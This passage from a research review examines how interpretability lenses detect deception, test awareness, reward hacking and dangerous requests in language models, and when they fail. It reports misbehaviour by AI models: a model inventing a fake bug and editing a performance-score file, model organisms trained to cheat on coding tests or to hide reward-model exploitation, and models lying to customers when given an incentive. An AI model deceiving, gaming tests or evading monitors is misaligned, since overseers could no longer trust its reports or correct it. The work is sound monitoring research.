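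This is stronger evidence than the readouts alone, because directions from generic text changed the model's behaviour on prompts very unlike that text. However, the researchers chose the tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, and compared the modified model only with an unmodified one. Removing 28 unrelated word directions would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general. The model avoided blackmail in 167 of the 180 modified runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

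The lens also gave relevant words in other audits. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. When the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the lens showed "manipulation". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the same words appear in honest transcripts.

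Two experiments did include a control model. Both used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. The first had learned to cheat on coding tests. On 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fraud" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten tokens at the start of the reply. The organism's readouts contained many of these words and the control's essentially none. But the words were already common after the organism had trained on documents that described the cheats, before it had practised any cheating, so they may partly reflect knowledge about cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

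The second organism had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the control model, and the logit lens found neither in the organism. Because the signal appears even on an arithmetic question, it resembles the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models. Such a shift is easier to detect than a lie on a single prompt, so this result may not carry over to a model that deceives only occasionally.

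### Lies about a known fact

A false answer is a lie only if the model knows the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues that first checks whether the model knows what the customer is owed. A separate pilot applied the pretrained lenses of Gurnee and colleagues to Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 16 scenarios. Each asked whether a customer was eligible for something, given a short policy and record, and had three versions:

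- an eligible customer, with an honest framing
- the same customer, with an instruction to deny eligibility
- an ineligible customer, with the same instruction.

The readout was the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", averaged over the layers between about 50% and 90% of the model's depth. At the end of the question, the honest and deceptive framings gave similar readouts for the eligible customer. At the first token of the answer, the readout was lower under the deceptive framing in both models.

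This drop is hard to interpret, because a model that follows the instruction answers "no". Suppose knowing that the customer is eligible adds 2 to the readout, while the planned answer adds 3 if it is "yes" and subtracts 3 if it is "no". The readout is then 5 for the honest answer and −1 for the lie, although the knowledge is the same. Comparing eligible and ineligible customers avoids most of this problem, since the instructed answer is "no" for both. In Qwen, the readout separated these two cases at the end of the question, but Llama didn't show the same clear pattern. The result is promising for the generic lens, but 16 scenarios and two models are too few to measure its reliability.

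The pilot also covered only lies that the prompt requested. In the benchmark's dialogues with customers who were owed something, Qwen made false claims 33–38% of the time when it had only a business incentive, and 91% of the time when told to lie. The figures for Llama were 47–50% and 94–98%. Dialogues with only an incentive would test the lens better, because the model lies without being told to and the benchmark has already checked what the model knows.

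Honesty steering vectors raise the same issue if they come from persona prompts, which tell the model to act as an honest or a dishonest person. The difference between the mean activations for the two personas may represent playing a dishonest role and miss lies the model tells because it has an incentive to. A vector has this fault if it changes the lies the model is asked to tell but not the incentivised ones.

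### False facts in the prompt

In the opposite case, a model repeats a false statement apparently because it accepts it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained Qwen3-8B to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. It then counted falsity words at the end of the tag, using the lens fitted on 24 generic texts. The original model averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010.

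Two controls make it unlikely that the count was near zero because training had changed the model so much that the old lens no longer worked. Refitting the lens on each trained model still left a difference of at most 0.004 between false and true facts. The old lens also still detected falsity in the trained models, where another set of false statements gave counts of 0.31 to 0.34 in the system prompt without the tag, compared with 0.00 to 0.01 inside the tag.

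The readout still doesn't establish that the model believes the facts. When a user challenged it twice, the trained model kept asserting the false fact in only 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A fact's falsity count didn't predict whether the model would stop asserting it (a rank correlation of 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the tag, it kept asserting the fact in 55% of conversations, and was less likely to do so for facts with higher counts (a correlation of −0.37).

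A model might accept a fact until someone objects, or training might have made it less ready to express doubt about anything in the tag. The lens measures a model's readiness to output words, so it can't easily distinguish a model without doubts from one trained not to express them.

### Recognising a dangerous request

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the lens to compare how well six models distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. They fitted a lens for each model on 100 pretraining-like prompts. They tested the models on 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, so that violent words alone wouldn't separate the two sets.

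Each prompt's count is taken at the last token before the reply. It includes every token in the lens's top 100, in any layer, that is on a list of 170 safety words. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random dangerous prompt gets a higher count than a random harmless one. The last column gives the share of replies to dangerous requests that an automatic grader scored as harmful.

| Model | AUC | Harmful replies |
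|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The generic lens separated the prompts well in five of the models. For the sixth, Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the internal distinction between dangerous and harmless requests is weak. But their list mixes words for danger with words for refusal. Removing the refusal direction could lower the count by stopping the model from preparing a refusal, even if the model still separated dangerous requests from harmless ones internally. Separate counts for the two groups of words would help tell these explanations apart.

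The behavioural column may overstate how often the model with extra safety training gives harmful answers. That model usually says that the request is illegal and then offers an alternative, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the grader misclassifies these longer answers as harmful. Its high rate therefore isn't clear evidence that the model recognises danger and helps anyway. The test also used forbidden requests rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how the lens performs on disguised requests.

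Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower comparison that changed only one number. A user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a standard dose or a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. While the model was still reading this sentence, the lens showed "safe" for the first dose and "dangerous" for the second. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed words such as "pain" for both. This suggests that the generic lens can detect an assessment of danger, not just alarming vocabulary, but it is a single example.

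### Calibrating scores on benign prompts

A raw score for a word like "harmful" means little without knowing what is normal. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, a defence against attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply, used published lenses without refitting them. From these they derived separate directions for refusal and for harmfulness, and took the cosine c between each direction and the hidden state. They then standardised it as

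z = (c − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosine on 500 benign prompts and their replies. They calculated these separately for each layer and direction, and for two kinds of position: the start of the assistant's turn and the tokens within the reply.

Suppose the benign mean cosine is 0.28 at the start of the turn and 0.10 within the reply, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.30 is then one standard deviation above the mean at the start of the turn and four above it within the reply. Without separate calibration for each position, the two would look equally suspicious.

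Calibration removes a constant offset and puts scores on a common scale, but it doesn't change the lens's directions. If a direction's effect reverses during an attack, its standardised score will still have the wrong sign. The benign prompts used for calibration are also a second reference distribution, so a mean from short chats may be wrong for long coding sessions, where words such as "attack" and "kill" have ordinary technical uses.

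The false-alarm rate matters especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, and a threshold catches 60% of them while flagging 5% of the honest replies. The auditor gets 60 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.2% of the flagged replies are deceptive. The threshold may still help the auditor choose which transcripts to examine, but it can't establish that a particular reply is a lie.

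### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Auditors usually can't know whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test unless its output mentions this. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it judges that it is being evaluated. Its reasoning rarely mentions evaluation. When the system prompt identified it as a model with this habit, it used the sign in 99.7% of answers on the MMLU exam and 14.8% of answers in real user conversations. Adding a statement that it was not under evaluation lowered both figures to 0.2% or less.

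The researchers then tried to predict the sign from hidden states before it appeared. They tested 22 readouts from a Jacobian lens fitted on the original model, using different word lists and ways of combining them. They also tested mean-difference directions, built the same way as steering vectors. The table gives the AUC at the start of the assistant's turn for two of the lens readouts and two of the directions.

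| Test prompts | Lens: "fictional" and "simulation" | Lens: longer word lists | Direction from stated contexts | Direction from spontaneous recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.485 | 0.661 |

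Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The BBH scores are hard to trust because the prompt's first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The median of 0.717 for the readout with longer word lists is probably optimistic, because this readout is the best of the 22 on these same benchmarks. To measure what chance could produce for the directions, the researchers tested 12 neutral directions, using the same procedure to choose a layer. They took the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' AUCs on each of the four benchmarks. The median of these values was 0.692, higher than the best evaluation direction's 0.661.

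The two lens columns used the same lens and the same hidden states, so the difference between 0.531 and 0.717 comes from the scoring. The words "fictional" and "simulation", which Gurnee and colleagues used, suit a staged story like the blackmail scenario. But the section sign mostly tracked a different kind of recognition. It was more common on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (correlation 0.42) and slightly less common where it had suspected the user of evaluating it (−0.09). A readout for one kind of evaluation awareness can therefore miss the other even if the fitting corpus is suitable.

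The two directions differ in their reference prompts. The first came from 16 pairs of prompts that state the context, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The second came from comparing hidden states just before the original model remarked on a test with states before similar sentences that contained no such remark. The second did much better on real conversations, which suggests that examples of spontaneous recognition make better references than statements of the context. The second direction was still near chance on the last two benchmarks.

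The direction from stated contexts was much better at steering than at detection. Steering the model towards evaluation raised the rate of section signs from 5.0% to 40.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Steering the other way lowered it from 14.8% to 0.9% in real conversations. A written statement that the model was under evaluation raised the HarmBench rate more, to 94.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues had found the reverse, that classifiers could detect a behaviour but steering vectors couldn't change it. A direction can work for steering but not for detection if, for example, recognising a test moves the hidden state by 1 unit along it, while unrelated differences between prompts have a standard deviation of 5 units. Classifying prompts by their position along the direction then gives an AUC of only 0.56, but adding 10 units, ten times the natural shift, can still change the answer.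 Successful steering is therefore not evidence that the same direction will work as a monitor.

### When the lens finds nothing

A null result is ambiguous because the lens, the scoring or the model organism could be at fault. The false-facts study ruled out the lens by refitting it on each trained model, but the scoring and the model organism need different checks.

| Possible explanation | Check |
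|---|---|
| The word list misses the concept | Build the list from separate labelled prompts, including other languages |
| Further training has made the lens out of date | Refit it on the trained model with the same text |
| The fitting contexts are too different | Refit it on contexts like the test prompts |
| The concept appears elsewhere | Search positions and layers on separate prompts, then test on new ones |
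| The model doesn't hold the concept in a form it could put into words | Train a classifier on the full hidden state |
| The organism is unlike an ordinary model | Repeat the test on an organism trained in another way |
| The model doesn't represent the concept at all | Rule out the other explanations, and confirm that the lens works where the concept is certainly present |

The fifth explanation may be important for practised behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can perform automatic computations without the representations the lens reads, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not need those representations either. A lens could then miss the misbehaviour regardless of which text the researcher used to fit it.

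Model organisms can also give misleading results because of how researchers train them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared 19 organisms with added quirks and found that the logit lens recovered the quirk better in those that had kept more of their general ability (a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores). They didn't test the Jacobian lens, but loss of ability could affect it too. Donnelly and colleagues' organism kept most of its ability, although its typical outputs became roughly two to five times shorter. Training on one narrow subject can cause the opposite error by leaving a trace that makes an organism unusually easy to read.

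### Refitting the lens on deceptive text

The results from generic lenses leave open what a lens fitted on deceptive, adversarial or oversight-related text would show. He and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese lenses provides a design for finding out. For deception, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect three corpora: general web text, honest assistant transcripts, and transcripts in which the model under test lies. Match the two sets of transcripts in topic, length and format.
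2. Fit two lenses on separate samples from each corpus, using the same number of prompts for all six.
3. Apply every lens to the same hidden states from new scenarios, with honest and deceptive versions of each.
4. Compare how well the lenses separate the two versions, using word lists chosen in advance.
5. Use each lens to predict the effect of adding or removing a word's direction, then carry out the intervention.

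The honest transcripts are necessary because web text differs from a deceptive transcript in many ways. If both transcript lenses differed from the web lens but matched each other, the cause would be the conversational format rather than deception. Jailbreaks and evaluations would each need a similar pair of corpora, since mixing all three kinds of prompt in one corpus could cancel opposite effects.

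The lies should come from the model under test, because Jacobians computed on another model's lies would describe reading a lie rather than telling one. KnownLieBench could supply suitable dialogues, because it checks the model's knowledge before each one. An average over all positions would again mostly measure ordinary text, since a 50-token lie takes up only 2.5% of a 2,000-token transcript. Cutting every transcript to its first 128 tokens might remove the lie altogether. The researcher could instead average over the positions just before and during the lie, and over matching positions in the honest transcripts.

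If the deceptive lens separated new lies better than the honest one, then some null results from generic lenses would probably be due to reference mismatch. If the deceptive lens predicted interventions better but detected lies worse, this would support the suppression example, and auditors should keep using generic text for detection. If the two lenses performed equally on both tests, this would suggest that the choice of corpus hardly matters for this kind of lie.

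At the rate He and colleagues report, 11 GPU-hours per 100 prompts for a 9-billion-parameter model, six lenses would take about 66 GPU-hours. A smaller version could compute lens vectors for only 50 words, which needs 5,000 backward passes per 100 prompts, compared with 409,600 for a full matrix in a model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream.
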